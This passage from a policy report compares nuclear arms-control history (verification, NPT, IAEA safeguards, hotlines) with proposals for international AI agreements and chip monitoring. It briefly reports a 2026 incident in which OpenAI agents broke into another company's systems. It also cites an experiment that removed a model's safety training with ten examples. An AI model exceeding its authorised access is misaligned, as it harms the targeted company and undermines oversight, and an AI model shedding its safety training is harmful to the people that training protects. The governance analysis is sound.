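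Daley shows that this could happen, but not how likely it is. The numbers could just as well move the other way. His main remedy, which he calls filterability, is to design the monitoring so that proof of compliance comes out separately from all other information, and to let the inspected country check what left the building. The cloth or metal covers on New START warheads did this. Proving that a training run stayed within its declared size is much harder, and Daley says it is still conjecture whether a filter could withstand a hostile government.

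Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is more optimistic, finding that the strongest verification systems for arsenals, test bans and nonproliferation have had no known major failures and caught the few known attempts at serious cheating, although weaker earlier systems did fail. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons were based, which was at least as sensitive as the location of a data centre. Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of checking AI chips would be no worse than those that nuclear negotiators overcame.

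To prepare, engineers would have to develop affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing the data on them, and governments would have to set up a limited system early, with the legal power to expand it. Baker argues for starting small on the grounds that every strong nuclear inspection system grew out of a weaker one. Washington and Moscow, for example, tried inspections on intermediate-range missiles before accepting them for long-range ones.

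Baker and Daley disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because Baker's optimism depends on solving a problem that Daley thinks may have no complete solution. The history also raises two difficulties for Baker. Moving from satellites alone to the INF inspections took 15 years, long enough for AI developers to release several generations of models. Random checks would also work less well than they did on missiles, because a single hidden training run could produce the model that the agreement was meant to prevent. But there are far fewer very large data centres than there were missiles, so monitors might be able to watch all of them. A counting rule like SALT II's could also leave inspectors with less to investigate, by treating every data centre wired for large training runs as doing one unless its owner proved otherwise.

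### Leaving an AI agreement

Governments also want to know how they could leave a treaty. Daley doesn't address this, but Finke surveyed the exit clauses of nuclear, biological, naval and environmental treaties. Most of the arms control treaties let a country leave if it decides for itself that "extraordinary events" have endangered its "supreme interests", as long as it gives notice.

| Treaty | Notice | Use of the exit |
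|---|---|---|
| NPT | 3 months | North Korea in 1993, reversed just in time, and again in 2003 |
| New START | 3 months | None, though Russia suspended its participation |
| ABM Treaty | 6 months | United States, December 2001 |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 12 months | None |
| Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 | 2 years | Japan, December 1934 |

Finke says the NPT requires six months' notice of withdrawal, but the treaty requires three. North Korea claimed in 2003 that it needed to give only one more day's notice because it had used up the rest in 1993. Many governments still do not accept that it left.

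None of the treaties Finke examined defines the point at which it has achieved its purpose and can end. An AI agreement would probably need to, because most people who propose a limit on training compute want it to be temporary. Finke suggests a five-year limit, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for safely raising it. The parties could then accept those conditions, extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

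Finke recommends four months' notice for early withdrawal. The figure comes from a scenario in which a country outside the agreement buys enough chips to catch up and starts building a data centre. The fastest such project so far took about four months, so members could leave in time to stay ahead. Four months is short for a treaty. In a study of 86 international agreements that Finke cites, only about 28% had a shorter notice period.

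The scenario is less useful if the departing country is the United States or China, which would already have the chips. A run the size of Grok 4's takes nearly five months on 100,000 chips, so the others would have about nine months between the notice and the finished model. On a million chips the same run takes about two weeks, so nearly all the warning would come from the notice period. A longer notice period would protect members from one another but leave them more exposed to outsiders. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider could realistically catch up, but a great power could still leave.

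### The hotline and the AI incident channel

Rivals can also agree to warn each other of accidents, which requires no inspectors. During the Cuban missile crisis, American officials needed almost 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from Khrushchev. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow. It used teleprinters rather than telephones because written messages are harder to misunderstand. During the 1967 Arab-Israeli war, President Johnson used it to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying to help a damaged American ship, not to join the fighting.

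In 1971, the two governments added rules for what to report. Each promised to tell the other immediately about any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon and about unidentified objects on its warning systems if they could cause a nuclear war. Each also promised advance notice of certain missile tests.

The United States and China have so far made about as much progress on AI as the superpowers had made on nuclear weapons by 1963. Trump and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI safety at their Beijing summit in May 2026. During Xi's visit to Washington in September, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical, except that the American one uses Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI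 safety channel* (2026) reports that the two sides also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

Neither announcement contained anything like the 1971 list. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would tell the other. An AI incident is also harder to recognise than an accident with a bomb. The July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems might qualify, but a government could learn of such an event weeks later, from a company that would rather keep it quiet. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That could help them agree on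 what counts as dangerous. But Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that the leaders' support will produce only a communication channel unless there are agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise follow-up.

In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend regular meetings with a narrow agenda, modelled on the two countries' military talks about encounters at sea. Those talks began in 1998, but China cancelled them in 2022 after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in 2024. In February 2023 China's defence minister also declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Moscow and Washington kept their line open through much worse disputes. Whether Beijing will answer during a crisis is probably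 a bigger uncertainty than the channel's technology.

### The Shenzhen meetings

Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, nine months after New START expired. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text of their joint statement, which has four points. One repeats that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. It sets no date for the dialogue, limits no weapons and does not mention AI.

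Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the three announced no arms control talks. Putin said that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration. China has long refused to negotiate three-way cuts because the United States and Russia each have several times as many warheads as it does. Its objection is reasonable by the standard of political symmetry, which Wan and colleagues consider important.

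Trump and Xi discussed AI separately. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not take major military action on its own (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This would go further than the 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. But the Chinese account (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026) mentions no such agreement. It reports Xi as saying that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control.

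Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government has explained how the military understanding would work. It would also be very hard to verify, because satellites can count missile silos but no outside observer can tell whether an officer considered a computer's recommendation or simply approved it. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

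## Atoms for Peace and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The arms agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union covered weapons the two countries already had. To keep other countries from building their own, governments offered help with peaceful nuclear technology in return for a promise not to make bombs. The first such offer, Atoms for Peace in 1953, required very little in return. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 required much more, and several proposals for AI copy it.

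### Eisenhower's offer

On 8 December 1953 President Eisenhower told the UN General Assembly that knowledge of atomic weapons would eventually reach other countries, possibly all of them. In the speech, *Atoms for Peace* (Eisenhower, 1953), he proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium and fissile material to a new international agency. The agency would guard it and allocate it for medicine, farming and electricity in "power-starved areas". Contributions would be small at first, but countries could start without an agreement on worldwide inspection, which negotiators had failed to reach in 1946.

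Eisenhower also hoped that the contributions would begin to shrink the stockpiles, but the American stockpile kept growing until 1967 and the bank of material stayed small. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, points to other motives. The initiative helped legitimise nuclear technology despite its risks, drew public attention away from the bomb and gave the United States a leading part in writing the rules. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, objected in 1954 that power reactors would spread the material for bombs.

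Most of the help that followed came directly from one government to another. Congress loosened the Atomic Energy Act in 1954 to allow it. The United States trained foreign engineers and supplied research reactors to more than two dozen countries, including Israel, Pakistan and Iran, while the Soviet Union helped China, North Korea and others. In August 1955 scientists from 73 countries met in Geneva and exchanged about a thousand papers, many of them newly declassified. Within a few years anyone could read how to extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. The IAEA, the agency Eisenhower had proposed, opened in 1957.

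### India's path from CIRUS to a bomb

In 1956 Canada agreed to give India a 40-megawatt research reactor, later named CIRUS, and the United States sold India the heavy water the reactor needed. India promised both countries that it would use their help only for peaceful purposes. The IAEA did not exist yet, and neither supplier insisted on inspections.

CIRUS started up in 1960. India learned to make its own fuel for it, which left Canada with less to withhold. In 1964 India opened a plant near Mumbai to extract plutonium from the fuel, using a method the Americans had published. China tested its first bomb that October, and Indian scientists soon began studying nuclear explosives. In 1971 the Canadian prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, warned Indira Gandhi that an explosion would put nuclear cooperation at risk. She replied that there was no need to interpret the agreements for a hypothetical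 case. On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device in the Rajasthan desert. The plutonium came from the Canadian reactor, according to a guest post for the Council on Foreign Relations.

India called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion". The phrase sounded less absurd then than it does now, because American and Soviet engineers had both tried using nuclear explosions for excavation, and the NPT provided for sharing the benefits of such explosions with its members. India had not signed the NPT. Canada considered the test a breach of the 1956 promise and ended its nuclear assistance to India. The main supplier countries began to coordinate their export rules.

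The help India received did not include a weapon or any part of one. India built the plutonium plant and decided to test. It might have managed without Canada's reactor, CIRUS, but it didn't start up a large research reactor of its own design until 1985, so CIRUS probably saved it a good deal of time.

### Whether civilian help spreads the bomb

In *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009), the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann tested whether India was typical, using more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed by pairs of countries between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to complete one, especially if they also faced a security threat. Even training people and supplying research reactors had this effect, and Fuhrmann concluded that no assistance is "proliferation-proof". In their introduction to a set of studies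 on the subject, Gartzke and Kroenig report that Brown and Kaplow found a similar effect for the IAEA's own technical aid.

Nicholas Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, disagrees, at least about programmes that generate electricity. He finds that countries with these programmes have not been significantly more likely to seek the bomb, or to succeed when they did seek it. Miller accepts that reactors make a bomb technically easier, but he thinks politics offsets this. A country with a power programme buys from foreign firms and usually has inspectors, so other governments are more likely to notice secret weapons work. It also has more to lose from sanctions.

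The two findings can both be true, because Fuhrmann counts all kinds of civilian agreements and Miller counts only programmes to generate electricity. India, for example, had no nuclear power station until 1969, nine years after CIRUS started up. A government that already wants a bomb has a good reason to ask for reactors, so Fuhrmann could find a link between help and weapons programmes even if the help made no difference. Only ten countries have ever built nuclear weapons, so a few unusual cases can also change the result.

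Miller calls the old fear that reactors would spread nuclear weapons partly a self-defeating prophecy, because the people who held it introduced the inspections and sanctions that reduced the risk. If so, his results support strict conditions on nuclear aid but provide little evidence about aid without such conditions, which is what India received.

### The bargain of 1968

The United States and the Soviet Union wrote most of the NPT together, and it entered into force in 1970. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other member joins as a country without nuclear weapons.

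| Article | Main terms |
|---|---|
| I | Nuclear-weapon states may not give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other countries make them |
| II | Other members may not make or accept nuclear weapons |
| III | Members without weapons accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material, and exporters must require safeguards on what they sell to such countries |
| IV | Every member has an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear technology, and those able to help should do so |
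| VI | Every member must negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament |
| X | A member may leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests |

The NPT has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). South Africa joined in 1991 after dismantling its weapons, and France and China joined the next year. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed, and North Korea says it has left. These are four of the nine nuclear-armed countries. The number of members makes the treaty look somewhat more effective than it is, because a country that never wanted a bomb gave up little by joining. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, argue that the treaty worked because the great powers made it central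 to their foreign policy, protecting countries that complied and threatening those that did not.

The safeguards in Article III have detected some violations and missed others. Article IV has caused more argument, because the right to peaceful technology can include enrichment and reprocessing plants. A member can therefore get close to a bomb legally, and Iran has defended its enrichment programme as a right under Article IV. Most members without nuclear weapons see the article as part of what they were promised in return for signing. It became less valuable to them in 2008, when supplier countries agreed to sell nuclear technology to India, which had tested bombs and never joined the treaty.

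North Korea's record shows the weakness of Article X. North Korea joined the treaty in 1985, largely because the Soviet Union would not supply power reactors to it otherwise. The Soviet Union never delivered them. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The treaty does not oblige a country that leaves to return what it received as a member. In 2009 the UN Security Council encouraged exporters to write into their contracts a right to take back what they had supplied. That would not have stopped North Korea, which made its plutonium in a reactor it had built itself, apparently from published British designs.

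Disarmament under Article VI has the weakest record. The large cuts since the 1980s came mostly from the end of the Cold War, and none of the five recognised powers is now negotiating further cuts. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, notes that President Macron announced in March 2026 that France would enlarge its arsenal. Article VI sets no deadline, so other members cannot easily prove a breach. They also gave up their best source of pressure in 1995, when the treaty's initial 25-year term ended and its members extended it indefinitely in return for promises that included a test ban.

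### The review conference of 2026

Members meet about every five years to review the treaty and try to agree on a final document by consensus. They have succeeded at only four of eleven conferences, and 2026 was the first time they failed three times in a row. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the 2015 conference failed when the United States rejected a plan for a conference on banning weapons of mass destruction from the Middle East, and the 2022 conference failed when Russia objected to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power station.

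The main dispute at the 2026 conference was about Iran, whose nuclear sites the United States and Israel had attacked. The United States insisted on a sentence saying Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it and complained that the text no longer condemned the attacks, as an earlier draft had. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, wrote four drafts and decided on 22 May not to put the last one forward.

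That draft would have committed the nuclear powers to very little anyway. According to the United Nations, it had dropped its references to no first use of nuclear weapons, a successor to New START and human control over nuclear weapons. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames both the Iran war and the five recognised powers' reluctance to discuss disarmament. The treaty remains in force, but the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, warned these powers that if they neglect their own promises, they should not assume that others will keep theirs. The next conference is in 2031.

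### What an AI bargain could offer

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a club of countries with common AI safety rules and takes its name from Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech. Members would share benefits that could include cheap access to the best models, help adapting them to local needs, computing capacity and cash. O'Keefe wants recipient countries to help design these benefits from the start, since many in the developing world feel that the IAEA's programmes fell short. A member that broke the rules could lose its access to advanced chips and models.

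India's use of CIRUS suggests judging each offer by what a country could keep after breaking its promise.

| Offer | Rough nuclear parallel | What the country keeps if the supplier cuts it off |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a model over the internet | Medical isotopes from a foreign reactor | The answers it has already collected |
| Chips in its own data centres | A research reactor | The chips, until they fail or become outdated |
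| A copy of a model's weights | Published methods for extracting plutonium | The model, permanently |
| Training for its engineers | Training at American laboratories | The skills |

O'Keefe recognizes this problem and says that benefits must be generous but must not help a member that defects. Online access fits these conditions best, but a cautious government would trust it least, because the supplier could switch it off during an unrelated dispute.

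Emery-Xu and his co-authors call their version of the treaty for AI "NPT+". A few powers would keep the most advanced AI to themselves, agree on norms for using it and compensate everyone else. The three consider this the only multilateral approach with a strong precedent for a powerful military technology, mainly because it requires so little of the great powers. Tracking chips across borders is also less intrusive than inspecting what countries do with them. But the excluded countries would resent what they would lose, and companies in the leading countries would want to sell to them. The leading governments might also overlook cheating by their allies, as the United States did with Pakistan in the 1980s.

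Emery-Xu and colleagues think NPT+ would be most useful if the incentive to take risks fell as AI improved. Something like this happened with nuclear weapons, since a country that can already retaliate gains little from another warhead. If each new AI model instead keeps bringing a large advantage, the permitted developers will go on racing, and excluding others will not make the race safe. The competition between American and Chinese companies looks much more like the second case.

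Other drafts make access depend directly on safety rules. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues says its first article, a ban on developing superintelligence, follows Article I of the NPT. *Article I*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, goes further by allowing only members to own or operate chips that, unsupervised, might lead to superintelligence. This is stricter than the NPT, which left India free to run reactors without joining.

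The offers countries actually receive have more to do with rivalry than with safety. OpenAI (2025) promises partner countries local data centres and a customised ChatGPT, and says it wants AI around the world to run on American technology rather than Chinese. The US government promotes packages of American AI technology for export. A Biden administration rule ranked countries for access to AI chips, and the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* recalls that India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates objected to being put in a second tier. India had refused to sign the NPT for a similar reason, because the treaty gave five countries privileges that it denied to the rest.

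### The line between civilian and military AI

All these bargains depend on sharing the useful part of AI without the dangerous part. A country with a power reactor still needs an enrichment or reprocessing plant to make a bomb, but AI has no equivalent barrier. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American drug company, normally used its software to avoid toxicity. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe how its researchers used AI to search for toxic molecules instead, and within hours had 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX.

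Horowitz and Kahn add that even an old, crude bomb transforms a country's position, whereas the military value of AI rises gradually with performance. An AI treaty would therefore have no obvious threshold like the first bomb, which Article II tries to stop countries from acquiring.

Röhrlich replies that the nuclear line was never as clear as this comparison suggests. Most nuclear crises have involved disagreements about where peaceful use ends, and governments settled on thresholds through long political and technical negotiations. They often adopted the controls that countries would accept, which were not always the most reliable. India's "peaceful" explosion and the long dispute over Iranian enrichment support her view. AI negotiators could likewise set a threshold by agreement, such as a limit on training compute. They would still be at a disadvantage, because inspectors can measure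 how enriched uranium is but not whether a model is civilian.

### Countries that can already download a model

Open-weight release, in which a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, makes conditional access much harder to enforce because the developer cannot recall copies or monitor their use. Gomes (2026) reports in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that the website Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and that some recent ones run on ordinary computers. He also cites an experiment in which researchers removed a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. The model was one that its developer sold access to online, so keeping weights private does not protect the safety training if customers can retrain the model.

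Gomes argues that restricting open models without offering an alternative would push users towards smuggled chips, foreign suppliers and unmonitored systems. He would let model weights circulate and build the checks into the chips, which could record or limit what they run. This might work for large data centres once they have new chips, but it would do little about the small models that people can already run at home.

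Leading countries still have something to offer, because downloading a model does not provide the computers to run it for millions of people. Gomes cites a 2024 study that found only 30 countries had public cloud centres with AI chips. A supplier could provide that capacity on condition that the country followed safety rules, and could withdraw it later. It could also offer newer models than the free ones. Models soon go out of date, so the country would keep needing replacements, and the supplier would have more lasting influence than Canada had over India once CIRUS was running. Help with defending banks, hospitals and power grids against AI-assisted attacks might be worth even more to a small country, and would carry less risk than handing over model weights.

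These offers will be less persuasive if free models are good enough, as Horowitz and Kahn expect they may be for most business and many military uses. Their success therefore depends heavily on China, whose companies publish the best open-weight models. When the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the NPT, they were the main suppliers of enriched uranium, and a country that both refused had few other suppliers. Today, a government that rejects American safety conditions can download a Chinese model instead.

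## How IAEA safeguards work and what they have caught

NPT members without nuclear weapons must let the IAEA check their nuclear material. These checks, called safeguards, work much like a financial audit. Inspectors compare a government's accounts with what they find in its plants, so they are much better at checking plants the government has declared than at finding undeclared ones.

### From declaration to report

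A government first declares its nuclear material and sends the IAEA the designs of its plants. Inspectors use the designs to work out where someone could remove material and where to take measurements. Each plant's operator keeps a running account of its material and, usually once a year, measures everything on hand. Inspectors check the results by counting and weighing items, measuring their radiation and sending samples to the agency's laboratories. Between visits, seals show whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras record any movement.

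The IAEA's safeguards glossary lists ways to cheat, such as replacing fuel with dummies, falsifying records, or borrowing material from another plant for the day of the inspection. To detect cheating, analysts compare the inspectors' findings with satellite images, trade data and tips from national intelligence agencies. The agency draws a conclusion about each country every year. It cannot punish violators itself, but it reports any violation it finds to its Board of Governors, made up of 35 countries, which can refer the case to the UN Security Council.

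In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in 191 countries, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). About 900 people work on safeguards, fewer than 300 of them as inspectors. Safeguards cost very roughly €150 million a year from the regular budget, plus voluntary contributions. That budget is much smaller than the estimated cost of training Grok 4.

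### Significant quantities and deadlines

To judge how large a loss of nuclear material matters, the IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount that might be enough to make a bomb, allowing for waste in manufacturing. It also estimates how long a well-prepared country would need to turn each type of material into metal bomb parts, and sets a goal for how soon inspectors should detect a loss.

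| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | The same | 1 month |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

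Inspectors could meet the one-month goal and still be too late to stop a country making the parts. But the estimates assume the country has already built and tested everything else it needs, and that work would give other governments more chances to notice.

### Why the accounts never balance

The basic calculation is

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

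The amount of nuclear material unaccounted for should be zero at a power reactor, where fuel arrives in sealed assemblies that inspectors can count. It is almost never zero at a plant that dissolves fuel and turns plutonium into powder, because every measurement has some error and material sticks to the equipment.

Japan's long-delayed Rokkasho reprocessing plant shows how much measurement error matters. At full capacity it is supposed to separate eight tonnes of plutonium a year, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Japan could be building irresistible terrorist target, experts say* (2014), though SRS Watch (2023) cites a figure of 6.6 tonnes from Japan's electric companies. If a plant handles 8,000 kg a year with a measurement uncertainty of 1%, its annual accounts cannot distinguish a loss of about 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, from that uncertainty.

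Inspectors can be confident of detecting a loss only if it is even larger. Suppose the 80 kg is a standard deviation and inspectors want a false alarm in only 5% of years. They would set the alarm at a shortfall of about 132 kg (1.645 × 80). A real loss would have to be about 263 kg (3.29 × 80), or 33 significant quantities, to have a 95% chance of setting it off. The theft of a single significant quantity would raise the chance of an alarm only from 5% to about 6%. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, reports a similar estimate of 246 kg for Rokkasho by Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

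More frequent measurement helps. If the plant could close its accounts every month, the smallest loss that inspectors could reliably detect within one month would fall to about 22 kg. That is still nearly three significant quantities, and a thief could take a little each month. A badly calibrated instrument would also repeat the same error in every measurement.

Lyman describes two plutonium shortfalls at Tokai in Japan. By 1994 the operator of a fuel plant there could not account for about 69 kg, most of it apparently stuck in the equipment. The IAEA wanted the operator to cut open the sealed work chambers and recover it. The operator agreed only after a campaign group made the shortfall public, and spent $100 million on cleaning and new equipment. In 2003 Japan admitted that a reprocessing plant at the same site had measured 206 kg less plutonium over its lifetime than it should have received.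 Japan later attributed all but 59 kg of this to waste and radioactive decay.

At Sellafield in Britain in 2005, a pipe leaked liquid containing about 190 kg of plutonium for eight months before anyone noticed. The safeguards staff noticed a discrepancy before the safety instruments gave any warning. Nobody has shown that any of this plutonium was stolen, but the errors could have hidden a theft.

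This is why inspectors also rely on seals, cameras and their own presence. *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) describes a small German reprocessing plant that produced only about 300 kg of plutonium a year but needed inspectors on duty or on call around the clock. The plant's old paper charts let inspectors see at a glance what each tank was doing, whereas at later plants they had to search databases. Ehinger and Johnson also stress that inspectors need to be involved while a plant is being designed. Early operators had to notify the IAEA only six months before opening, too late to build in the right instruments.

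### Who found the secret programmes

Most known cheating has happened at places that governments did not declare.

| Case | Who found it first | What the IAEA did |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq before 1991 | Nobody found most of it until after the Gulf War | Inspected declared material and reported nothing wrong |
| Iraq after 1991 | Inspectors, with help from defectors and American intelligence | Uncovered and dismantled the programme |
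| North Korea, 1992 | The IAEA, from samples | Asked to inspect two more sites, and North Korea refused |
| Iran, 2002 | An exiled opposition group, at least in public | Confirmed the sites in 2003 |
| Libya, 2003 | American and British intelligence | Checked the dismantling |
| Syria, 2007 | Israeli intelligence | Visited in 2008, after Israel had bombed the site and Syria had cleared it |

The IAEA's most embarrassing failure was in Iraq. Inspectors regularly visited the nuclear centre at Tuwaitha while Iraqi scientists worked on enrichment in other buildings there and elsewhere. After the Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers. In June 1991 they photographed trucks carrying away enrichment equipment while Iraqi soldiers fired over their heads. The agency was right in March 2003, when it reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. The United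 States invaded that month, and American investigators later reached the same conclusion.

The IAEA's best detection was in North Korea. The country said it had separated a small amount of plutonium on one occasion. Chemists dated samples by their radioactive decay and found that it had done so several times. American satellite images then helped the agency identify two suspected waste sites. When the agency asked for access to them, North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT, and it eventually built a bomb anyway.

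In Iran, inspectors were late but found a good deal once they knew where to look. The IAEA has since concluded that three other undeclared locations were part of a structured nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s. It cannot say whether nuclear material from those locations is still outside safeguards, and inspectors have recently had almost no access to Iran, according to Anadolu Agency's *UAEA Başkanı Grossi, küresel nükleer silahlanmaya karşı uyarıda bulundu*.

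The Syrian case took 19 years to settle. ABC News' *UN report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026) reports that the IAEA has now established that Bashar Assad's government failed to declare a reactor, a fuel plant and a storage site. The new Syrian government told inspectors about another site in July 2026. Inspectors had to tear down walls there to reach about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, according to ABC News' *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says* (2026). Ten tonnes of natural uranium is one significant quantity, so the site held about seven.

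Inspectors therefore made the first discovery in only one of the five countries. That count understates the value of safeguards, because no country is known to have built a bomb with material it secretly took from an inspected plant. Iraq, Libya and Syria had to try to build separate facilities, which took longer and gave intelligence agencies more to find. Baker notes that every weapons programme that safeguards missed ended or came to light before it produced a bomb. Spies, defectors and, in Iraq and Syria, air forces deserve much of the credit.

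### The Additional Protocol

Iraq showed that inspectors could confirm a country's declaration was correct without knowing whether it was complete. The IAEA could already demand a special inspection of an undeclared site, but such a demand amounted to a serious accusation, and the agency hardly ever made one. In 1993 it began a programme to strengthen safeguards, and in 1997 its board approved the Model Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that each country can choose to accept.

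Under the protocol, a country also reports on its uranium mines, its research and its factories that make sensitive equipment, even if they hold no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit many of these places on 24 hours' notice, or sometimes two hours' if they are already on the site. They can wipe surfaces to collect dust, which may contain particles of enriched uranium or plutonium years after the work that produced them.

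By the end of 2024, 137 of the 182 countries with comprehensive safeguards had a protocol in force. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in only 75 of those 137. For most of the rest, it could conclude only that declared material was in peaceful use, because it was still checking for secret activities.

Baker found a clean record for the strongest inspection systems, which include safeguards under the Additional Protocol. This is encouraging but weaker evidence than it sounds, because countries with something to hide can decline the protocol. Assad's Syria never had one in force, and Iran applied it for some years but never ratified it. Lyman adds that the IAEA's head of safeguards conceded that the protocol could not guarantee finding every secret site.

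### An IAEA for AI

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and two colleagues wrote that the world would probably need something like an IAEA for superintelligence. The agency would inspect AI projects above a certain level of capability or computing power, require audits and restrict how developers release their models. The next month the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said that he favoured the idea but that only member states could create such an agency. In 2025 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind suggested combining an international research centre with an IAEA-like body to monitor unsafe projects. The UN has since set up a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI, but neither has inspectors.

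An AI inspector would probably start by counting advanced chips. If a country had five million of them and its records were off by 1%, 50,000 chips could be missing. On the assumptions used earlier, those chips could repeat Grok 4's training run in under ten months and would reach the proposed limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 14 hours.

However, the comparison with plutonium is too pessimistic in one respect. Chips are separate objects, more like sealed fuel assemblies than powder, so an accurate register should match the chips present exactly. If 1% of the registered chips were missing, an inspector who asked to see 300 chosen at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.99^300). The inspector would still have to rule out clerical errors and broken chips, and stop the owner from borrowing chips from another data centre.

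The register would not help inspectors find chips that nobody had registered. Inspectors faced the same problem in Iraq. Smugglers already move chips across borders, and radiation detectors cannot find them. Inspectors would do best to start counting chips at the factory, because few factories make advanced ones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) puts the number at fewer than two dozen in 2023.

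### Checking what the chips are doing

Inspectors would also need to know what the chips were computing. Ansari reviewed 20 ways to monitor AI hardware, verify claims about its use or enforce limits on it, and rated how ready each one was. Some appear in more than one readiness category because simple versions are ready sooner.

| Readiness | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Usable now | Visits to data centres, power readings, cloud billing records | Power readings alone cannot tell AI training from weather simulation |
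| Needs engineering | Chip registers, software that checks a chip's location | Registers miss chips that nobody reports |
| Needs research | Tamper-resistant counters on chips, proof of what a training run did, off-switches | No design has been tested against a determined government |
| Speculative | Chips that start a large run only when several governments approve | No prototype exists |

Locating chips looks fairly cheap. A trusted server sends a chip a coded message and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay shows the farthest the chip could be from the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers could do this for less than $1 million over several years. Software can also recognise AI training from power use and network traffic, and did so with 95% accuracy in one set of tests. But nobody has systematically tested it against users who try to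 disguise their work.

Proving what happened in a training run is harder. In one proposal, chips regularly record a fingerprint of the model's weights, and inspectors later repeat parts of the training to see whether the results match. This could reveal an undeclared run without inspectors having to watch all of it. But the methods are not yet secure or efficient enough for the largest runs.

Ansari's main finding is that a treaty would depend most on the least developed tools. Inspection visits are the exception, but inspectors cannot be everywhere at once. Verification features on chips could take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. By then, China may make enough advanced chips of its own to ignore conditions set by foreign manufacturers. Ansari thinks foreign manufacturers' leverage could weaken by about 2032 or last until about 2036. These dates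 are rough guesses, but they leave little time to develop the features and put them into use.

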